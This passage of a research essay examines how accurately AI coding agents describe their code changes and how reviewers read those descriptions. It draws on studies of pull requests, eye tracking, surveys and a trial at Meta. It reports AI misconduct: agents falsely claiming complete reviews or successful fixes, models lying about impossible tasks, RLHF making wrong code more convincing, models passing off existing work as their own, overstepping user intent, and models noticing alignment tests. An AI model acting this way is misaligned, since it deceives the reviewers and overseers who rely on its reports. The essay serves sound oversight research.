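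Projects still merged 115 of the pull requests flagged as mismatched. The data can't show whether reviewers noticed the mismatch. Some may have noticed it and merged the change anyway because the code was good. Some of the 115 may also have been flagged wrongly. If a quarter of the score's flags were wrong and projects merged those pull requests at the ordinary rate of 80%, they would account for about 84 of the 115. This estimate is rough, because false alarms may be more common for some agents than others, but it shows that the 115 merges are weak evidence about reviewers.

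Gong and colleagues also report that mismatched pull requests took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average against 16.0. A few very slow cases may account for much of the gap. The breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 merged pull requests, and its averages combine to about 34 hours, not 55.8. The three missing pull requests would explain the difference if each had stayed open for about five weeks. The researchers call the extra time roughly 40 hours of waste per pull request, but a pull request can stay open for days without anybody working on it.

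### Why similar text can still be false

Two other 2026 studies of agent pull requests from the same collection reached a more reassuring result. Both relied mainly on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the lists are very alike.

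*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared the descriptions of 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones with their diffs. Using the embedding model CodeBERT, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. A second embedding model gave 0.825 and 0.782. The descriptions shared very few words with the code, so the high scores must come from similarities the models detected beyond shared wording.

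The average CodeBERT score of 0.936 is weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because even the lowest score among the agents' thousands of pull requests was 0.72. The study also included only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of those that Gong and colleagues flagged.

Pham and Ghaleb compared samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests. They checked commit messages against the diffs indirectly, by having an older model write a new message from each diff and measuring how similar it was to the original. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. They also compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, and people scored slightly higher (0.88 against 0.86).

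Comparing descriptions with commit messages doesn't involve the code. If an agent wrote "log each rejection" in both places, the texts would match perfectly even if the diff added no logging. Pham and Ghaleb also had GPT-4o grade commit messages, and the median grade was 4 out of 10 for agents' messages and 2 for people's. They concede that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness, and that a language model may prefer text written by language models.

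Similarity is a poor test of truth because a false description usually mentions the same things as a true one. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, give an example from Nomad, a program that schedules work across many computers. A model wrote the commit message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3", but the change added support for versions below 3, and its new line of code checked for those versions. The message has the right program, subject and number, but it misstates which versions the change affects.

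Three sets of results support this objection. Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as an alternative to their own score. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, but only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

Liu and colleagues tested whether similarity to the code could separate false commit messages from true ones. Three embedding models scored between 0.52 and 0.62, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The published figures also suggest that false messages were, if anything, slightly more similar to the code than true ones. A model that copies names from the diff without understanding them would produce that pattern. A combination of several signals scored 0.75. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark of deliberately falsified messages for testing detectors.

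*LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each in two settings, on writing commit messages from a diff and the issue behind it. Adding the most similar past commit from the same project made the messages more like the developers' own on all five automatic measures, but two human raters rated them less correct for both models in both settings. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the average correctness score fell from 4.63 to 4.38 out of 5. The past commit probably helped the models imitate the project's style but also led them to include details that didn't belong to the change.

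### False statements in commit messages

Liu and colleagues also measured how often generated commit messages are wrong. They took 268 code changes from a large public collection, had three models write a message for each, and checked the results by hand. They counted a message as a hallucination if it contradicted the change, contradicted itself, or failed to do the job, for instance by copying the input.

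| Model | Hallucination | Annotators unsure | Too generic to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 21.6% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| CCT5 (220 million parameters) | 19.5% | 5.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 14.2% | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Most of the hallucinations contradicted the code change. If all the uncertain cases were false too, the rates would be between 25% and 38%.

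These are small models from 2023 and 2024 that the researchers trained further on commit messages. The researchers left out commercial models because of the cost. Current coding agents use much larger and newer models, so the table is a poor guide to how often their commit messages are false.

Errors in generated commit messages are hard to judge. In one study, two annotators' agreement on commit messages was only 0.30 and then 0.38 in two practice rounds, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached 0.96 after discussing their disagreements. Both had at least five years' experience in computer science and software engineering, and they were reading single messages specifically to find errors. A reviewer with other work to do is unlikely to be more reliable.

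Liu and colleagues also accepted any message that meant the same as the developer's original without checking the original further, which could hide some errors. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) inspected about 108 commits by hand and found that, except for trivial changes, the developer's own message rarely summarised the change accurately.

Studies of newer models report ratings but apparently no comparable error rates. In the study by Ren and colleagues, an expert and a graduate student rated messages for 50 commits without knowing who or what had written them. The models' messages averaged between 4.32 and 4.72 out of 5 for correctness, and the developers' messages averaged 4.01. In *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025), which included GPT-4.1, raters also preferred generated messages to the developers' on every criterion.

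The human-written messages may have been at a slight disadvantage because Ren and colleagues' raters gave full marks only if the diff or the issue supported every statement. A developer who mentioned a reason for the change from a conversation with a colleague could lose marks for a true statement.

An average mark also can't be converted into an error rate, and two tools that are very different for a reviewer can have the same average. A mean of 4.6 could come from 20% of messages getting a 3, the mark for minor errors or unsupported information, while the rest got a 5. It could also come from about 13% getting a 2, the mark for major factual errors, and the rest a 5.

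Generated messages did worse on completeness. Average scores for GPT-5.5 ranged from 3.06 to 3.59, where a 3 meant that the message described the main change but left out important information. The developers' messages had the same weakness, averaging 3.18. The ratings suggest that a reader of a current model's commit message should worry more about omissions than false statements. The understated description of the payment change would be a typical case.

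### Claims about the agent's own work

Error rates look much higher when researchers check agents' claims about their own work, such as whether a fix succeeded or which files they read. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports that agents gave developers in real conversations, and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

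In one of their examples, a user complained that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The diff contained the change the agent described, so a search for phantom changes would have found nothing.

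This 37% isn't comparable with the 1.7% for pull request descriptions. A report can contain many claims, and one bad claim was enough to include it in the 37%. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went further than the evidence, even if nobody had shown them to be false. But their annotators read the agent's records, while Gong and colleagues used rules based on length, file types and wording. Some of the gap is probably because a careful reader can find more errors than those rules can.

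Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The most common problem was overstated success, which appeared in 69.3% of the claims. Users sent another 4.3 messages on average to deal with such a claim. The sample includes only claims that users caught, so it probably underrepresents subtle errors.

The newest models still make false claims about their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave twelve models five tasks that required them to review a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. The files were small enough for every model to read in full. The study used each run's record to determine which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

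Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every file in 39 of its 100 runs, admitted to the gap in 25, and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

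These were reviews of existing files, so the results don't measure descriptions of code changes. They are more relevant to automated reviewers and to claims such as "I checked every place that calls this function", which reviewers often can't confirm from the diff.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents create and improve other agents, compared their final reports with the record of each run. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but it had never run the version it delivered. A reviewer with only the report and the finished code could not have known this.

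## What reviewers do with generated descriptions in practice

The three views predict different behaviour. If explanations help, reviewers use the description to choose which lines to examine and which claims to test. If explanations persuade, reviewers believe the description and spend less time on the code. If reviewers' behaviour depends on how much effort checking takes, the same reviewer will test a claim when that is easy, accept it when it isn't, and ignore the description when the diff is quicker to read.

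To tell these apart, researchers would have to record what reviewers looked at and whether they then made the right decision. No study appears to have done both with model-written descriptions. The closest evidence comes from project records, gaze recordings, surveys and a trial that timed reviewers at Meta.

### Responses to five agents

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* measured 11 features of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and examined how people responded to them. Four features concern the size of the change, such as the number of files and commits. Six concern the description, covering its length and its number of headings, list items, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases per 1,000 characters. The last is whether the title follows a convention of starting with a word like "fix" or "docs".

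| Agent | Typical description | Merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Short, with many headings and list items for its length | 82.6% | 0.02 h |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 0.90 h |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1.95 h |
| Devin | Near average length, with conventional titles | 53.8% | 8.91 h |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13.0 h |

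The merge rates count the 2,312 pull requests that were still open as unmerged.

The researchers found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and earlier completion, and suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers see the purpose of a change sooner. They add that simpler changes or better code could produce the same pattern. This is a serious possibility because the pattern comes mostly from one agent, Codex. It was the only one of the five to use more headings and list items than average, and it also made the smallest changes in the fewest commits. Counting headings per 1,000 characters also favours short texts. A 400-character description with two headings scores 5, while a 3,000-character description with six headings scores 2, though the longer one may be just as easy to navigate.

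The timing raises a bigger doubt about what Codex's merge rate means. Half of its finished pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff. Those descriptions had little chance to persuade anybody, whether the developers who prompted Codex inspected the work before opening the pull request or merged it without any review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. That developer asked for the change and already knows its purpose, so a description is less useful to them than to a colleague.

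Only 7,408 of the 33,596 pull requests (22%) received a comment from a human reviewer. The researchers had removed everything written by bots, which was more than half of the 94,865 records, and records without text, which probably include approvals without a comment. If a pull request has no comments, a reviewer may therefore have read the description carefully and had nothing to add, or nobody may have opened it.

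The comments people did write were a poor guide to their decisions. Cursor received the largest share of negative comments but had the second-highest merge rate. The researchers note that reviewers often used negative comments to criticize presentation, not to reject the code. If "presentation" includes the description, some reviewers read it closely enough to complain about it and still merged the change.

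Longer descriptions don't reliably go with slower reviews. Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which description length was the factor most closely related to how long a pull request stayed open. Copilot fits that result, with long descriptions and a median time of 13 hours, but Claude Code's descriptions were at least as long and its median was under two hours.

### Where reviewers look

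*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to record what reviewers looked at, which project records can't show. The study followed the gaze of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers presented the files as pull requests, planted faults in them and provided no tests. In two of the files, a label marked one or two stretches of code as the work of an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI and gave a time and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

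In fact, people had written all of the code before October 2021. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a stretch of code with a label and others saw the same code without one. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers treat code they believe a model wrote. It doesn't show how they respond to a model's explanation of a change, because no participant read one.

Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about five seconds (a third) on a six-line stretch and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line stretch. It made almost no difference on very short or simple code. The researchers counted only fixations, moments when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds.

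They also measured how far the eye jumped between fixations, because short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming. The label did not change these distances. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, though many said they had.

The researchers did not score how many of the planted faults participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time did any good. They had also told participants in advance that their performance would not be assessed. They do cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more faults.

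Twelve of the 32 participants (37.5%) said they changed what they looked for in labelled code, and the change depended on how much they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected fewer logical errors from a model than from a person, so they concentrated on readability and on whether the code matched the rest of the project. Those with less trust concentrated on the logic, and one developer explained that AI-generated code might pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". A generated description that raises trust could therefore steer reviewers away from the most important faults without shortening the review.

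The other 20 reported no change, but even they tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled code. Some individuals' behaviour also differed from what they reported. For example, a test manager who trusted AI code more than human code said he paid labelled code little attention unless he had time to spare, but his recorded gaze stayed longer on the labelled stretches.

The researchers had included the prompt mainly to make the label realistic, but it mattered more than they expected, and 14 participants used it in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. Seven treated it as documentation and read it before the code to learn what the code did. Two did both.

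People who think explanations help would expect readers to go back and forth between the description and the code, which can expose a mismatch. Reading the prompt first is closer to what the students did when they predicted the output of the described function instead of the actual one. One labelled function in the experiment converted Celsius to kelvin, as its name and prompt indicated, but the comment inside it described a conversion to Fahrenheit. A participant who compared the name, prompt and comment would have caught the error, but one who used the comment to understand the code would have started with the wrong idea.

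Because unlabelled code came without a prompt, the extra looking time may partly reflect the additional text and not just suspicion of AI. The study can't separate the two effects. It does suggest that reviewers will check code against a statement of its purpose from outside the code when they have one. Unlike a generated description, a prompt is written before the code exists by the person who wanted the change, so it can't repeat a mistake the model made later.

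### What reviewers report

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners how AI-written pull requests had changed their reviewing. The 239 respondents appear to be the same people as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

In free-text answers about practices they had adopted or dropped, 62.5% of respondents described deeper checks, such as running the code themselves, trying edge cases or reading the tests closely. One had stopped skimming new tests because agents write many that prove nothing. Many of the same respondents were among the 59.5% who described asking for things that a description might supply: a rationale from a person, disclosure of what AI had written, a description consistent with the code, or a named owner who would maintain the change.

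Those percentages are shares of the 200 substantive answers. As a share of all 239 respondents, each is about half. They are also self-reports by people who chose to answer a long questionnaire about code review, and reviewers may not describe their own attention accurately, as the test manager's gaze suggests.

Respondents rated how likely they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, changes that had passed the automated tests, first for human authors and then for AI. For tidying described as not altering what the program does, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's change but only 19.7% an AI's. This was the largest gap for any type of change, compared with 85.4% and 66.9% for documentation. A reviewer of a tidying change has to decide whether to believe the author's assurance that the program still behaves the same, so the drop suggests that people discount that assurance when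 it comes with AI-written code.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The question about AI always came second and, unlike the question about human authors, referred to additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship alone.

The respondents' most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, chosen by 64.9%. When asked what they required before starting, 56.9% chose a clear description or statement of intent. They seem to read the text at least far enough to judge whether it is worth continuing. A rule against vague descriptions would miss specific, fluent ones that are false, but it would catch placeholder descriptions, including those in the unfinished pull requests that probably explain part of the low merge rate for mismatches in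 *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*.

The respondents seem to know that a polished description is easy to produce. When they rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible, 82.4% gave high marks to a professional response to initial feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing. Rahman and colleagues argue that both are harder to produce without understanding the change than a fluent description is. That argument is less convincing now that an agent can also answer review comments politely.

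A larger survey suggests that reviewers' focus has changed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work, and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among the 322 who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the same group, 56% agreed that they now put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

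Focusing on the intent of a change could help or hurt reviewers' ability to catch defects. Some interviewees said they could concentrate on design because automated reviewers had already dealt with low-level faults. Others described fatigue and reviews that had become shallow or were skipped. A reviewer who thinks mostly about intent can get most of what they need from the description, and may look at fewer lines of code.

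Of the respondents, 44% said that authors now discuss the design with them less before submitting a change, while 20% disagreed. A reviewer who hasn't heard about a change's purpose beforehand has to learn it from the pull request, which may contain only the model's account of it. The survey had no question about who wrote the descriptions, and with a response rate of 9% it may overrepresent people with strong feelings about review.

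### The time that generated material takes

Unlike self-reports, a randomised trial can establish how generated material affects a review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Meta. When a reviewer commented on a line of code, a model wrote a patch to fix the problem, and the review page displayed it below the comment. The patch was meant to save work for the code's author, who could accept it with a click.

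From 17 October to 21 November 2024, Meta compared reviews with and without patches generated by GPT-4o. Code changes spent 5.5% longer in review, including time waiting for a reviewer, when the page displayed the patches (p = 0.029). Reviewers also spent longer on the review page, by 6.7% according to the results table and 5.5% according to the text.

Engineers said they felt obliged to vet the patches before approving a change. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if the reviewer didn't approve or reject any. Reviewers seem to have felt responsible for the fixes because they had written the comments.

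Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them, but kept showing them to authors. In a second trial, from late November into December, time in review rose by 0.42% and time on the page by 1.24%, and neither increase was significant. Authors accepted patches for 10.5% of the comments that called for a fix, about the same as the 10.7% before.

Collapsing the patches probably caused the improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the two headline figures suggest. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for time in review in each trial. The gap between 5.5% and 0.42% is then only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and could be due to chance. The trials also ran at different times, so other conditions may have changed.

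The patches in Meta's trial were code, not explanations, and they arrived after the reviewer had found a problem. The trial supports only the point that generated material takes attention even when nobody asked for it. A description also takes attention, unless it saves more time on the diff than it takes to read. Meta did not measure whether reviewers caught more or fewer defects, so the extra minutes may have been added to the usual review or taken from the time for reading the author's code.

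Reviewers in the trial also checked generated code that they could have ignored, which is a counterexample to the idea that people approve generated work without scrutiny. But the patches were usually short, so checking took little effort, and the reviewers had just been thinking about the problem, so they knew what a correct fix should do. Reviewers of a long pull request from an agent have neither advantage.

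### Whether reviewers stop reading

Reviewers might learn to skip generated descriptions that are long and either usually accurate or usually useless. Some people have clearly lost patience with them, such as Kenton Varda, who banned AI-written change descriptions from his team. But this is opinion, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether reviewers read generated descriptions less over time.

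Measurements conflict on whether people review agents' changes at all. Agarwal and colleagues examined the full pull request histories of public GitHub projects and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had dropped towards 14%, about the same as for human-written ones.

In a study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues followed individual reviewers and found the opposite. The reviewers approved more and commented less over time, as one would expect if they came to believe that errors are rare. Both results could be true. Projects may have started requiring human review while each reviewer's attention declined, and teams that adopted agents later may have been stricter from the start.

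Agarwal and colleagues found that even the direction of some trends depended on how they counted. Agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. This is partly why the researchers turned to what practitioners had written, using a language model to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by theme. They built a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships, which they present as a set of hypotheses to test. The documents contain many claims that reviewing has become shallower, but these claims show what people believe about review, and a model may have written some of the documents.

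The fall in unreviewed merges doesn't show how reviewers use generated descriptions either. Project records list a change as reviewed whether the reviewer read only the description before approving it or ignored the description and spent an hour on the diff.

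## Whether training makes models convincing rather than correct

A language model can misdescribe a code change by accident. Some researchers expect training to make the problem worse, because developers train models partly to win people's approval, and people approve of work that looks right. This training could make a model's mistakes more convincing without making them rarer.

### What approval rewards

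In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

The raters miss some errors, so the reward model learns to score some wrong outputs highly. The share of outputs that people approve, A, is

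A = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The share of outputs that people approve is A = sa + (1 − s)b, where s is the share of outputs that are correct, a is the share of correct outputs that people approve, and b is the share of wrong outputs that people approve. A model can raise A by being right more often or by making its wrong outputs easier to accept.

Suppose half of a model's code is correct, and its raters, like the invented reviewer who worked without explanations, approve 75% of correct code and 40% of wrong code, or 57.5% overall. Approval rises by 3.5 points if the model gets another ten percentage points of its code right, but by 5 points if raters instead become ten points more likely to accept its wrong code. Once they accept half of the wrong code, ten more points of correctness add only 2.5 points of approval, so the model gains less from being right as its mistakes become more convincing.

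If half of a model's code is wrong, and raters approve 95% of correct code and 10% of wrong code, then raising the share of correct code by ten points adds 8.5 points of approval, while raising the approval rate for wrong code by ten points adds 5. Training on approval is therefore most worrying for work that raters can't judge well. The risk also depends on which improvement a model learns more easily, which only an experiment can settle.

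### Programs that passed the students' tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Earlier researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive. Wen and colleagues instead used ordinary training methods and measured how well people judged the models' outputs.

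In the programming half, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people judged programs. Participants mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

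Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run tests of their own, and earned up to $9 for a confident correct judgement. The other half of the experiment, on question answering, used two different reward models:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
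|---|---|---|---|
| Programs; passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions; careful raters without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; preferences of users of a public chatbot site | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only the questions and puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training.

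For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Approving a wrong program raises both rates, whereas approving a correct one raises approval and lowers errors. The students had become worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, so their d' fell, which is worse than the effect of explanation A in the invented example.

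The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. In one case the original model put its logic in a separate function, where a student could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops instead. Its program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

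The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one puzzle, the program had to decide whether a cinema clerk who starts with no change can serve a queue of people holding notes of different sizes. The original model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there had been two, and the student spotted this by reading the code. The trained model's program included the check but was wrong for another reason, and it passed all five tests the student wrote.

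Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, but the group was small and the average increase was only just significant (p = 0.049). The reward also came from two tests rather than from people's approval, though the researchers chose the tests to imitate human judgement.

The more important limit for code review is that the students judged programs without explanations. The result suggests that training can make flawed code harder to catch, but it can't show that training makes a model's explanation of the code more persuasive.

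### Arguments with invented evidence

The question-answering half did include written arguments. Llama 2, also with 7 billion parameters, chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, so few people could have read one in that time. The readers were in roughly the position of a code reviewer with a long diff, a description and little time.

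After the model was trained on the careful raters' judgements, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those raters had no time limit and were told to do their best, so more careful ratings did not prevent the problem.

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model backed a wrong answer with quotations full of economic statistics, and a reader commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model also tended to argue for one answer and end with the other, which the trained model did less. In the study by Si and colleagues, readers without the evidence most often recognized wrong explanations by such contradictions, so approval training may remove a useful warning sign.

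### A better reward

Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded correctness, meaning the right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. They then collected human judgements on 160 of the original 250 items. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after the approval-based training. The students who judged programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

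This comparison makes it unlikely that RLHF misleads people regardless of which reward it uses. Both programming rewards came from running tests, but training misled students when the reward used two simple tests and not when it used the full set.

The readers of arguments reacted differently to the better reward. They often said they were unsure, because the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to argue for it. Similarly, rewarding a coding agent for passing tests would do little to improve its explanations. The reward depends only on the code, so it gives the model no reason to describe the code truthfully. Any pressure on the description has to come from somewhere else, such as raters who read the agent's closing message.

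These models are tiny by current standards and their base versions date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model rewarded based on whether people approved a code change and its description together.

### Errors, overclaims and deception

The convincing mistakes in this experiment may not have involved any intention to deceive. An earlier team had used a detector that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. It picked out, almost perfectly, the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues tried this kind of detector on models that had learned to mislead as a side effect of RLHF, and it did little better than guessing.

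It is more useful for a reviewer to distinguish false or doubtful claims by how they relate to what the agent did. For example, an agent might change how a program retries failed payments and write, "The retry fix works."

| What the agent's record contains | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A suitable test that passed, on a test server that behaves differently from the bank's | Error: the evidence supports the claim, but the claim is false |
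| Only a check that the program starts | Overclaiming: the claim goes further than the evidence, and might still be true |
| A failed retry test | Deception, in the sense that OpenAI uses |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. It overlaps with overclaiming, since it includes final answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning.

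A reviewer who sees only the pull request can't tell which row of the table applies. A reviewer who also has the agent's record can recognise the overclaim and the deception, but not the error, because in that case everything in the record supports the claim.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's explanation for deception is much the same as the argument about approval. During reinforcement learning, models may learn to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or finished tasks.

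To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. Some were coding tasks that were too large to finish or needed a network connection or hardware the agent didn't have. OpenAI then measured how often the models' responses to impossible coding tasks were deceptive. It also had another model read the reasoning behind a large sample of real ChatGPT responses and flag deception. On an internal test set, 81% of that model's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

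| Reasoning model | Deceptive on impossible coding tasks | Flagged in real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 1.6% |

The large fall from o3 to GPT-5 is the best evidence that honesty training works. Part of the fall on coding tasks may come from practice, since the training tasks resembled the test. But the rate in ordinary traffic also fell by more than half, so some of the improvement seems to have carried over.

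The trend doesn't continue in the later versions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate fell sharply in real traffic but rose on the coding tasks. OpenAI attributes some of the rise to tasks that didn't match the codebase the model was working in. GPT-5.2 tended to build the missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI calls "arguably benign" because the model did attempt the work. If that is right, the test counted some honest but misguided effort as deception.

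GPT-5.2 also became less likely to report that an image was missing, and strict formatting instructions seem to have contributed. When prompts set strict output requirements, such as only an integer, it answered despite the missing image in 88.8% of cases, compared with 54% under looser instructions. A pull request template with a required heading for test results might similarly pressure an agent to fill in that section, though OpenAI did not test this.

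Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran a separate test for OpenAI with an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did not act deceptively on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour.

Rates like these depend heavily on what counts as lying. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5's rate of covert action on the Impossible Coding Task dropped from 57% to 2.1% when the researchers adopted a stricter definition of deception. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and its predecessors is probably sound if Apollo judged all three models the same way. Comparing the 29% with either GPT-5 figure, or with OpenAI's own coding test, could easily mislead.

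GPT-5.5 also remarked more often than earlier models that it might be in an alignment test. It did so to at least a moderate degree in 22.1% of Apollo's samples. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Estimates from real work

Impossible tasks are rare in practice, so OpenAI has also tried to predict how a new model will behave on ordinary ones. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took earlier ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and measured how often these replies were deceptive. For GPT-5.5, it did the same with its employees' coding sessions, simulating the responses of outside systems.

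The monitor rated GPT-5.5 as slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely to act as though existing work was its own. In a pull request, that could produce a phantom change, which is a change that the description claims but the code doesn't contain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates remain low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a rate of about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's employees. That rate covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services as well as inventing research results, so the rate for misreported work alone must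 be lower.

OpenAI's figure of one in 400 is much lower than the 37% that Yang and colleagues found for work reports, but it covers only serious misbehaviour, while theirs counts every overclaim. Reviewers are probably misled mostly by claims that nobody would call outrageous but that the agent never checked.

All the system-card figures are for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. Other developers' models also misreport their work. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have done complete reviews, but the results don't show whether training caused the false claims or whether their rate is falling.

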